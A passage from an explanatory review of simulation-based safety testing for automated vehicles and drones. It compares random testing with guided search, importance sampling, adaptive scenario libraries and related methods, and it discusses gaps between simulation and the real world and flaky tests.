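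Giamattei and colleagues also investigated why MORLOT had learned so little. Q-learning improves its estimates when the same situation recurs. They found that the code identified a situation by combining 19 unrounded values, although Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding the values and dividing the road into a grid. Two situations therefore almost never matched exactly, and the table grew by nearly one row per step.

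After violating the easier requirements, MORLOT also spent much of its remaining time trying to make the car hit signs or traffic lights, which no method managed in any run. MORLOT works on whichever unviolated requirement currently gives the highest reward, and the reward rises as an object gets closer. A car on a normal road is always fairly close to signs and traffic lights, so the requirement not to hit them gave a high reward throughout.

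### A redesigned agent

Giamattei and colleagues then built an agent whose only goal was to make TransFuser hit the vehicle ahead. They replaced the table with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned to similar situations. In 20 runs per route, this agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn. An agent with the same goal but with the table did no better than random testing on any route, so simplifying the goal alone was not enough.

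The left turn shows that an agent can earn rewards without causing many collisions. The new agent received a small reward at every step for bringing the two vehicles closer together, and a very large one for a collision. It learned to steer the vehicle ahead so that the distance shrank. On the right turn, this made the vehicle hit obstacles and block TransFuser's lane, which led to collisions. On the left turn, the distance also shrank, but the vehicles rarely collided.

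Random testing did well on the left turn partly by accident. Only four of the 17 possible actions affect the vehicle ahead, and random left and right steering tend to cancel out. The vehicle therefore drove nearly straight and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend. Its rear often stayed in the lane, and TransFuser drove into it.

The collisions were much alike on all three routes. The vehicle ahead stopped partly in the lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. The agent caused twice as many collisions on two routes, but this doesn't mean it found twice as many weaknesses. Correcting this one weakness might remove most of the failures that both methods found.

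### Searching around real crashes

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reports a larger saving. Zhou used 143 real crashes between two passenger cars in China to set the ranges of four parameters in a rear-end scenario: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the car in front brakes. Dividing these ranges into steps gave 60,480 possible tests. The study tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator.

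The search is a version of simulated annealing. It changes one parameter, moves to a nearby scenario that it has not yet run, and simulates it. It takes smaller steps after a crash and larger ones after a safe run. Zhou compared it with random testing, a genetic algorithm, and a simpler version that does not look for nearby untested scenarios.

| Method | Share of tests that ended in a crash | Share of all crash scenarios found by any method |
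|---|---|---|
| New search | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| Simpler version | 13.6% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random testing | 4.4% | 25.1% |

A test from the new search was about five times as likely to end in a crash as a random one. The simpler version reached about three times the random rate, so the search for nearby untested scenarios contributed a good part of the gain. But random testing finds its first crash after only about 23 tests on average, so the new search is most useful for finding as many of the crash scenarios as possible.

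The figure of 96.8% overstates the share of crashes the new search found, because it counts only crashes that at least one of the four methods discovered. If 4.37% of random tests crash, the full set of 60,480 should contain about 2,640 crashes. The published percentages imply that the new search found about 1,860 of them, or 70%, and random testing about 480, or 18%. They also imply that the new search ran about 8,070 tests rather than the stated 11,000. If so, its result is more impressive, because it used fewer tests than the other methods. Zhou gives one set of figures per method, without repeated runs or a significance test, although differences this large are unlikely to be due to luck alone.

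*DeepQTest* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2023) also tested Apollo. It used reinforcement learning to change the traffic, and it used real weather data to make the conditions realistic. Over 20 repetitions, its agents caused more collisions than random testing or a greedy method did. They took 10.57 seconds on average to cause a realistic collision. That time excludes training, which a full comparison would add.

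### Contests with drones and cars

In the drone-testing contests of 2025, tools had to place obstacles so that a drone would fly dangerously close to them. The drone ran PX4-Avoidance, an open-source program that uses a camera to steer around obstacles. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) compared two tools with a baseline in three case studies and ranked them by the failures they found and the variety of their tests.

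*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes an entrant that generated its tests almost at random. The tool draws obstacle layouts from a chosen range and estimates the drone's path with a simplified simulator, which is meant to avoid most of the time the full simulator takes, which can be several minutes per test. It looks for layouts where the estimated path comes close to an obstacle, and a flight counts as dangerous if the real distance falls below 1.5 metres. *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a tool that used Q-learning to place the obstacles in the contest at ICST, a software-testing conference.

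Screening layouts with a simplified simulator can greatly reduce the time needed to find dangerous ones. Suppose a full simulation takes five minutes, a simplified one takes 30 seconds, and 5% of random layouts are dangerous. The simplified simulator flags 80% of the dangerous layouts and 10% of the harmless ones. Screening 1,000 layouts takes 500 minutes and flags 40 dangerous layouts and 95 harmless ones. Running these 135 on the full simulator takes another 675 minutes, so finding each dangerous layout takes about 29 minutes, compared with 100 minutes without screening. The tool saves this time by using knowledge of how the drone flies, and it doesn't need a search that learns from earlier results.

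The self-driving-car contests of 2026 set a different task. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which tools ordered existing tests so that those likely to fail would run first. This contest also included a random baseline, but its results don't measure how well a tool generates new tests.

### When guidance is worth its cost

These results fit a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a random test fails and c the time for one simulation. Random testing takes c/p on average to find its first failure. A guided method needs N simulations, plus an extra time h to choose each one and a fixed time F for training, tuning and engineering. It saves time only if F + N(c + h) is less than c/p.

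For the next table, we assume five hours of fixed overhead and ten seconds to choose each test. We also assume that the guided method needs 20 simulations when failures are common and 500 when they are rare.

| Probability of failure | Time per simulation | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 10 minutes | 17 hours | 8 hours |
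| 1 in 100,000 | 1 second | 28 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 minutes | 694 days | 3.7 days |

Guided search wastes time in the first row but is essential in the last. In the two middle rows, whether it saves time depends mostly on how long it takes to set up. If an engineer needed two weeks to write a scoring function, random testing would finish first in both.

The number of simulations, N, depends on whether the score leads the search towards failures. If the score gives no useful information, N is likely to be at least 1/p, and the guided method takes more computation than random testing however rare the failures are. If the score leads the search away from failures, as the distance between vehicles did on the left turn, N can be larger still. Even a clear score does not guarantee success. In the test of the 120 limit, a higher speed always gave a lower score, but ARIsTEO and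 ATheNA still found no failure in any trial.

Random testing has other advantages that a count of simulations leaves out. Random tests can run in parallel, so 100 computers would cut the 694 days in the last row to about seven. A search that has to wait for each result before choosing the next test would still take 3.7 days. A tester can also check each random run against every requirement. In the contest, a tester could have checked all ten requirements for the car with one set of 1,500 random simulations, while most of the guided tools searched separately for each.

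It therefore makes sense to start with random tests and a few obvious ones written by hand. If 300 random tests all pass, the failure probability is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, and the tester can weigh the likely effort of more random testing against the effort of setting up a search. If the tester switches to a search, the 300 results can serve as the first training data for a surrogate model.

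## Can tests chosen to be hard show how often a system fails?

The share of hard tests that a system fails depends on how the tester chose them as well as on the system. If a better search raises that share from 10% to 20%, the system is still as safe as before. The same problem affects any score that counts failures among tests chosen to be hard. For example, *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a maximum score and subtracts one point for every scenario the vehicle handles badly. An algorithm looks for scenarios that lower the score, so a more effective algorithm gives the same vehicle a worse score.

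To get a failure rate from hard tests, the tester needs to know how often each situation occurs in real use and how often the tests included it. Importance sampling corrects the rate by weighting each test result by the first frequency divided by the second.

### Weighting the tests

Let P(x) be the real probability of a scenario x, and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. F(x) is 1 if the system fails in that scenario and 0 if it passes. The failure rate in use is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

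failure rate = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [F(x) P(x) / q(x)]

The right-hand side is the average value of the bracket when scenarios come from q. The tester can therefore draw n scenarios from q, run them, and calculate:

estimate = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Each test has the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it. If the tester draws a situation 1,000 times as often as it occurs in real use, a failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure.

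Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van in one drive in 10,000, and the system fails in 20% of those drives and in no others. The true failure rate is then 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. A tester runs 1,000 simulated drives and has the child run out in half of them.

| | Drives with the child | All other drives |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Probability in the tests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
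| Weight | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 tests | 100 | 0 |
| Failures after weighting | 0.02 | 0 |

The system fails 10% of the tests, but the weighted estimate is 0.02 / 1,000, which is 1 in 50,000, as it should be.

Measuring this rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 5 million random drives. If half of the drives include the child, 900 are enough, about 5,600 times fewer. A tester who was certain that every failure involved the child could include the child in every drive and would need only 400.

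In general, the best q draws each scenario in proportion to its real probability multiplied by the chance that the system fails in it. Nobody can know this distribution exactly before testing, since it depends on where the system fails. Practical methods approximate it with a surrogate or a trained network, and the number of tests they save depends on how accurate the approximation is.

### When the tests miss a kind of failure

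Suppose the system also fails when low sun hides a traffic light, which happens in one drive in 20,000. The true failure rate rises from 2 to 7 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about this kind of failure and runs the same 900 tests, half of them ordinary drives. There is a 98% chance that none of the ordinary drives includes a failure caused by the sun. In that case the tester reports a rate of about 2 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10%, although the true rate is three and a half times as high. The standard error doesn't account for the missed failures, because the tester calculates it from the failures in the sample.

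In the other 2% of cases, the tests include such a failure, which has a weight of about 2. That single failure raises the estimate to more than 2 in 1,000, about 32 times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible sets of tests, so statisticians call it unbiased. But an unbiased estimate can be too low almost every time and far too high the rest of the time.

If the tester puts the child in every drive, the estimate becomes biased and will settle at 2 in 100,000 however many tests the tester runs. Importance sampling therefore requires q(x) to be above zero for every scenario where a failure is possible.

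Random testing is less prone to this mistake. After 900 random drives without a failure, the 3/n rule gives only a probable upper limit of 1 in 300 on the failure rate. That bound is weak, but it holds even if the testers don't know where the failures are.

### Scenario libraries that adapt to the vehicle

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) approximates the best q with a library of critical scenarios. It calculates a scenario's criticality by multiplying its frequency on real roads by the probability that a surrogate vehicle has an accident in it.

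Their example is a car that cuts in ahead of the vehicle under test. Each scenario combines a gap between the cars and a difference in speed. Dividing both into steps gives 3,420 scenarios, and their real frequencies come from 414,770 cut-ins recorded in a University of Michigan programme. The surrogate is a formula for how human drivers follow the car ahead, and it places 342 scenarios in the library. Nine tests in ten come from the library, where a scenario's chance of being chosen is proportional to how critical it is. The other tests come from the remaining scenarios, which are all equally likely to be chosen.

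The surrogate isn't the vehicle under test, so the library can contain harmless scenarios and omit dangerous ones. Harmless scenarios only waste tests, but omitted dangerous ones can distort the estimate, because each of the 3,078 scenarios outside the library comes up only about once in 31,000 tests. If one of them makes up a thousandth of real cut-ins and causes an accident, its weight is about 31, so the estimate is too low until the scenario comes up and much too high just afterwards.

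The adaptive version tries to correct the library before measuring the accident rate:

1. It runs 50 initial tests, about half of them from outside the library.
2. It compares each result with the surrogate's prediction and fits a Gaussian process to the differences. Before fitting, it separates scenarios in which the surrogate is probably right from those in which it is probably wrong, because the differences change too suddenly for a single smooth model.
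3. It runs 50 more tests, choosing each one where a correction should make the final estimate more precise, and updates the library after each. A few of these tests are random, in case the surrogate has overlooked something.
4. It draws tests from the corrected library and calculates the weighted accident rate.

Estimating the rate to within 20% took 190,000 tests with sampling at real road frequencies, 2,090 with the fixed library and 121 with the adaptive library, including the 100 tests used to correct it. Over 100 repetitions, the adaptive library also averaged 121 tests, with a standard deviation of 18.

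The comparison with the fixed library favours adaptation somewhat, because Feng and colleagues deliberately chose a surrogate that differed clearly from the vehicle. The vehicle was itself a computer model, and the scenarios had only two parameters. Only 21 tests remained for the final estimate, and about two of them would come from outside the library. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first 100 tests found every important error in the surrogate. That was feasible with 3,420 scenarios, but they acknowledge that scenarios with many parameters remain a problem.

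### Making ordinary traffic adversarial

In continuous traffic, every nearby driver makes a new decision several times a second, and no library can list all the combinations. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network to choose the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvres. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle can change lane to the left or right, or choose one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking.

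Most of the time, the surrounding vehicles behave as drivers do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network makes one vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The weight of a complete test is the product of the weights of all the vehicles' decisions. Decisions made with their natural probabilities have a weight of 1. Suppose drivers would cut in at a given moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the network raises this to 1 in 10. The cut-in then has a weight of 0.001. If another vehicle later brakes with a probability of 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, that adds a factor of 0.02. A crash after both manoeuvres therefore counts as 0.00002 of a crash.

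Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic affects whether there is a crash. Learning from all of it adds noise that hides the few useful examples. Feng and colleagues therefore keep only critical moments, when a generous estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second, is above zero. They delete the other moments and join the remaining ones, which is why they call the method dense reinforcement learning. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the vehicle under test to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lane into it. The method skips the 28 uncritical steps in between, so the network can connect the crash with the first manoeuvre.

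To test this part of the method, the researchers trained two networks simply to cause as many crashes as possible. One learned from all the data and the other only from critical moments, which meant discarding 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of the episodes completely. The first network made no progress, while the second learned to raise the crash rate.

To estimate the real crash rate, the network should aim to minimize the variance of the weighted estimate rather than to cause crashes. Its reward is zero for a test without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty for a larger weight. A large weight means that the network produces that kind of crash too rarely compared with real traffic. On average, the penalty equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of the true crash rate. Since the true rate is fixed, the network can reduce the average penalty only by reducing the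 variance.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the training data. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on its own tests, it caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. A rising number of crashes therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The most useful training examples are those that the current network rarely produces, so Feng and colleagues instead collected the training data with a separate, unchanging rule for choosing manoeuvres.

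The next table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 times |
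| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual vehicles that the team added to what the car perceived.

In the two-lane simulation, 0.32% of the adversarial tests ended in a crash, some 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic, which was about 1 in 6 million. After weighting, the adversarial results agreed with those from natural traffic. Feng and colleagues checked this by running 234 million tests in natural traffic, and they also compared the types of crash and the speeds at impact. But at that crash rate, 234 million tests contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison can confirm the overall rate to within perhaps 30% and provides little evidence about the rarer types of crash.

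The track results have no such check. Nobody can drive 25 million tests on a track, so that number must have been calculated from the estimated crash rate. If the adversarial traffic missed a type of crash, the estimate would be too low, and the calculated number of natural tests would be too high. The method would then appear to save more tests than it did.

The estimate is also accurate only if the model of natural traffic gives every manoeuvre its real probability. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, crashes that depend on one cut-in will have half the weight they should. The study mainly varied the road and the movements of vehicles, so the rates don't cover failures caused by weather or objects on the road. The counts in the table leave out the simulations used for training, but the same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second vehicle model, about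 1,000 times faster than natural traffic did.

According to Michigan Engineering (2023), Feng expects the method to work for medical robots and aircraft too. Each would need its own record of how often different situations occur, and a new medical robot may not have one.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate together

Developers of driving software need both a failure rate and examples of failures they can correct. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combined these aims in a method called BAMS, described in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*.

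The operational distribution was a collection of 44,911 short recordings of real driving. For each recording, a simulator produced 32 possible continuations. The score was based on the time to collision, which is how soon two road users would collide if they kept moving as they were. The team set the limit so that 1% of the recordings, about 450, counted as near-accidents.

BAMS describes each recording with 12 numbers, fits a Gaussian process to the scores, and uses it to calculate the probability p that an untried recording is a near-accident. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 5%. BAMS chooses the tests that should most reduce the average uncertainty over all recordings, so kinds of traffic that are common in the recordings influence the choice more than rare ones.

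"Multifidelity" means that BAMS can choose between a simulation that runs 32 continuations and one that runs five. The smaller simulation takes about a sixth as much compute but gives a less reliable score. The whole learning phase used as much compute as 50 of the larger simulations.

In the last step, BAMS draws about 2,250 recordings, favouring those with a high predicted probability of failure. It then weights the results to correct for how likely each recording was to be drawn, so the estimate remains unbiased even if the Gaussian process is wrong about some recordings.

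| Method | Share of near-accidents found | Typical error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| BAMS | 51% | 9% |
| BAMS without cheap simulations | 39% | 10% |
| BAMS with randomly chosen learning tests | 46% | 12% |
| Cross-entropy method | 10% | 21% |
| Importance sampling with a difficulty model | 5% | 23% |
| Monte Carlo | 5% | 37% |

Sinha and colleagues summarise this as finding ten times as many issues as Monte Carlo or importance sampling. They also report that the variance, which is the square of the typical error, was 15 times smaller than with Monte Carlo and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling. The difficulty model in that comparison uses simulations of earlier versions of the software to predict how hard a recording is.

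The comparison of variances with Monte Carlo seems too favourable to BAMS. If 2,250 recordings are drawn with equal probability from a collection in which 1% fail, the typical error should be about 21%, rather than 37%. The baseline probably added the extra error by assigning random scores to the recordings and then sampling according to those scores. The variance of BAMS is about five times smaller than that of simple random draws, which is still a substantial gain.

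The third row shows that most of the improvement doesn't come from active learning. With randomly chosen learning tests, the Gaussian process and the simulations that need little compute still found 46% of the near-accidents.

The cross-entropy method repeatedly moves its sampling distribution towards the worst results so far. It found recordings with very low scores, and its average score alone would have made the search look successful. But it found only 10% of the near-accidents, because it concentrated on some kinds of failure and missed others.

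A failure rate of 1% is high for an estimation method to measure, and 50 random simulations would have a 39% chance of including at least one failure. At a rate of 1 in a million, the learning phase would almost certainly include none, and the Gaussian process would have to predict failures from near misses. BAMS therefore needs a continuous score, a requirement that Sinha and colleagues list as a limitation.

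### Correcting a failure predictor during testing

A predictor trained on one agent can be wrong about another, as with the surrogate in the cut-in study. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) correct the predictor with results from the agent under test. They tried this on simulated agents that hunt prey together, agents that move to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker.

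Their method takes a fixed share of tests at random from the natural distribution. For the rest, it draws starting conditions until the predictor flags one as a likely failure. Suppose 20% of tests are random and the predictor flags 1% of natural conditions. A flagged test then has a weight of about 0.012, and an unflagged test has a weight of 5. Because no weight can exceed 5, a failure that the predictor missed can't distort the estimate as badly as in the earlier examples. However, unflagged conditions come up only a fifth as often as in random testing.

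Yang and colleagues use such weights to correct the predictor's training and don't report a weighted failure rate. But their results show how strongly the share of random tests affects what a tester sees. In the hunting task, after 150,000 tests with no random tests among them, 35% of the conditions that the predictor flagged were real failures, but it flagged only 10% of all failing conditions. When half of the tests were random, 15% of the flagged conditions were real failures, and the predictor flagged 42% of all failing conditions. A tester who reported the share of failed tests as the agent's failure rate would have given 35% with no random tests and less than 10% with half of them random, even though the agent was the same.

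When tests are scarce, the method combines three existing predictors and adjusts only their weights. After 10,000 tests, it identified failures better than retraining a single network did in all three tasks. The comparison favored the method because one of the three predictors had been trained on the agent under test, so the method mainly had to identify that predictor, which a tester with a new agent would not have.

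### The share of the input space that fails

All these methods require knowing how often situations occur in use. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by instead estimating the falsification volume, which is the share of the permitted input space in which the system violates its requirement.

Part-X treats the permitted ranges as a box and divides it into smaller boxes. It runs tests in each one and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness scores there. It classifies a box as satisfying the requirement if even a pessimistic prediction of the lowest score is above zero, and as violating it if even an optimistic prediction of the highest score is below zero. It keeps dividing the unclassified boxes until they reach a minimum size or the tests run out.

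For example, suppose the lowest predicted score in a box is 6 and the standard deviation at that point is 2. Subtracting 1.96 standard deviations leaves 2.1, so the box passes if no other point in it gives a lower value. With a standard deviation of 4, the result is −1.8 and Part-X cuts the box. Part-X continues to run some tests in boxes that have passed, and withdraws the classification if new results make it doubtful.

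Separate models help when the score changes suddenly, because each model only has to fit its own box. Pedrielli and colleagues also derive probabilistic bounds on how much of the space Part-X misclassifies, both for a single box and for all the boxes together.

Some researchers suggest that the falsification volume helps engineers understand how likely the system is to fail. That holds only if every permitted test is equally likely in real use. Suppose an emergency brake fails in 1% of the permitted combinations of speed and distance. Its failure rate on the road depends on how often drivers meet those combinations, which could be in one braking event in 100,000 or one in ten.

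The share also depends on the ranges the tester chose. Doubling the range of starting rolls in the F-16 benchmark by adding only harmless angles would halve the falsification volume without any change to the aircraft. An engineer who knows the operational distribution can estimate the failure rate by adding up the real probabilities of the failing boxes instead of their sizes.

Part-X is particularly useful when a search finds no failure, because it reports which parts of the space it has classified as satisfying the requirement and which are still undecided. If 90% of the space is classified as satisfying it and 10% is undecided, the estimated falsification volume is zero, but any of the undecided 10% could still fail, as could any part of the 90% that Part-X has classified wrongly.

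The bounds on wrong classifications depend on the Gaussian processes, which assume that the system is deterministic and that scores change smoothly within small regions, so they can miss a narrow pocket of failures between two tests. The 3/n bound, applied to tests drawn uniformly at random from the permitted space, needs neither assumption. Part-X may support a lower figure with the same number of tests, but only because it assumes more about the system.

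## Do failures found in simulation happen in the real world?

Nearly every failure described so far happened in a simulator. Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian. That result can mislead an engineer in four ways:

- The simulator is wrong. It might give the tyres too little grip, so that a real car would have stopped in time.
- The scenario could not occur. The pedestrian might have walked out of a solid wall.
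- No driver or controller could have avoided the collision. The pedestrian might have jumped out two metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h.
- The result does not repeat. The car might stop in time when the tester runs exactly the same test again.

A car can also pass a test in simulation that it would fail on the road. This error is more dangerous because engineers rarely investigate a test that passed. The underwater vehicle at Keyport showed that simulated and real behaviour can differ, and studies with cars have measured how often they do.

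### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Daniel Fremont and colleagues built a digital copy of some streets at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They simulated a car running Apollo as it turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, stopped partway and walked on. A Scenic program randomly chose when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds).

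The tests required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre and the side is 0.95 metres from it, so a violation in front of the car is nearly a collision, while one at the side may not be. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the requirement. The team's tool, VerifAI, can use earlier results to guide a search, but here it sampled from the Scenic program. The study tested whether simulated failures carry over to a real car, but it did not test whether guided search finds them faster.

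The team plotted the robustness scores and chose seven tests for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2). Three were marginal (M1 to M3), passing but close to failures, and two lay among other safe tests (S1 and S2). The team left out a group of failures with long starting delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy in front of a real Lincoln MKZ. The platform could not start automatically, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day for about 25 runs.

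| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

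F1 and F2 were also unsafe on the track in five of eight runs (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. The other five tests stayed safe in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%). If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 62.5% is very uncertain because it comes from only eight runs of two tests, and eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

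M3 was the only test that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track. It had a larger simulated distance than S1, so its score alone would not have shown that it was risky, but the failures near it did.

The team also checked how much of the gap came from the simulator rather than from the hand-triggered dummy. They took four track runs, worked out when the dummy had moved in each, and simulated each run five times with that timing. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 at their furthest apart, on a scale where an error of one metre or one second counts as 1. Repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight slope badly. The team concluded that the simulator could not yet support guarantees about the real car.

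Recordings from the track suggest that the driving software, Apollo, caused the six unsafe runs. In four of them, it kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian dummy and going first. In one, it predicted that the dummy would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before the impact.

### Small cars on a small track

Small vehicles make physical tests cheaper, so researchers can run many more of them. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and copied both in a simulator. Three different networks steered the car. While it drove, the researchers altered its camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five strengths. In separate tests, they added adversarial patterns designed to push the steering to one side. They rated each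 failure by how early the car left the track and whether it got back on.

| Result | Blur, fog, noise and similar effects | Adversarial patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Equally severe in both settings | 165 (58%) | 20 (56%) |
| Worse on the physical car | 76 (27%) | 0 |
| Worse in simulation | 44 (15%) | 16 (44%) |

With the ordinary effects, the car left the track in 197 of 285 simulated tests and 206 of 285 physical ones. It failed to get back in 152 of the simulated tests and 191 of the physical ones, a wider gap. Adversarial patterns worked better in simulation, which Stocco and colleagues attribute to its cleaner, more predictable images. Engineers relying on the simulator would therefore underestimate the harm from blur and overestimate the harm from adversarial patterns.

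Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers trained the networks. They trained each one twice, once on simulated pictures and once on real ones, so the tests in the two settings did not use exactly the same system.

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to run fewer physical tests. Of 86 tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car, 21 of them severely. They considered repeating on the car only the tests in which the network's uncertainty had been unusually high in simulation. This would skip 44 of the 86 tests and still find 21 of the 25 failures, whereas repeating 42 tests chosen at random would find about 12. But it would miss four of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The paper reports this loss as 5% because it divides the four missed failures by all 86 tests.

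### When the same test gives different results

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although neither the test nor the system has changed. Many driving simulators run on game engines, which are seldom deterministic, as *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) points out. Rounding and the order in which parallel calculations finish can both change the result. The system under test can also cause the variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes lift-control software that assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, so its decisions can vary even in a deterministic simulator.

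*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports tests of five combinations of driving software and simulator, using CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the combination, between 1% and 74% of tests gave a different verdict when repeated. The rate was lowest in a set-up that checked only lane keeping.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, controlling the driving network's own randomness. The number of violations varied between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios. This figure includes changes from one violation to two, so fewer scenarios may have switched between pass and fail. At one junction, repeated runs of the same scenario produced a safe crossing, a deadlock, a collision with another car,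 and a series of collisions that also involved a motorcyclist. In another scenario, a software bug let the car drive through a barrier.

Osikowicz and colleagues found no flaky tests in a second simulator, MetaDrive. But repeatable results can still be inaccurate, and MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, leaves out much of the detail in CARLA.

The usual remedy is to repeat tests, which takes time. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each. At that speed, one computer can run about 110 different tests in a day, or 11 tests ten times each.

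The number of failures this remedy misses depends on how the tester uses the repeated runs. Suppose a tester reports a failure only if it happens again in both of two more runs. A failure that happens in every run will always be reported. One that happens in half of runs has a 25% chance of being reported, and one that happens in a fifth of runs has a 4% chance. If the driving software causes the variation, the tester who discards these failures misses a real danger, because a car that hits a pedestrian in one run out of five is not safe.

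Running each test several times and keeping the worst result can reveal more failures, but some of the extra failures may be faults of the simulator. When Amini and colleagues did this in a random search, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with a single run per test. In one of their examples, a car that had driven normally in an earlier run left the road, entered a car park and crashed into a building for no visible reason.

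Recording how often each test fails avoids both problems but needs the most simulation. To save runs, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. The classifiers' F1 scores were between 82% and 96% in three of the set-ups, so they still made some mistakes. Other researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed 1% to 5% of its tests as flaky, which may have excluded situations where the car was close to failing.

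### Impossible scenarios and unavoidable collisions

Constraints can rule out many impossible scenarios before they run. For example, a Scenic program can require every car to start on a road, and a tester can limit pedestrians to speeds that people reach. These rules apply to the starting situation and the other road users, so they would not have prevented the crash into the building, which began as an ordinary drive.

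Constraints can also exclude real dangers from testing. A rule that keeps pedestrians off motorways excludes every test with a driver who has got out of a broken-down car. Testers seldom learn how many failures they have missed this way, because the excluded scenarios never run. Automated checks on generated images have the same weakness. Adaptive stress testing can still find rare scenarios because it penalises unlikely events instead of forbidding them.

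A simple avoidability check compares the available distance with the distance the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts after half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, and the tester might discard the test.

Discarding it would ignore the severity of the crash, though. A car that brakes as described hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h, while a car that doesn't react hits them at 50 km/h. The two cars would score the same if the tester checked only whether a collision occurred. A careful driver might also have slowed down before passing the parked van that hid the pedestrian. Whether the collision counts as avoidable therefore depends on how early the tester allows the car to act differently.

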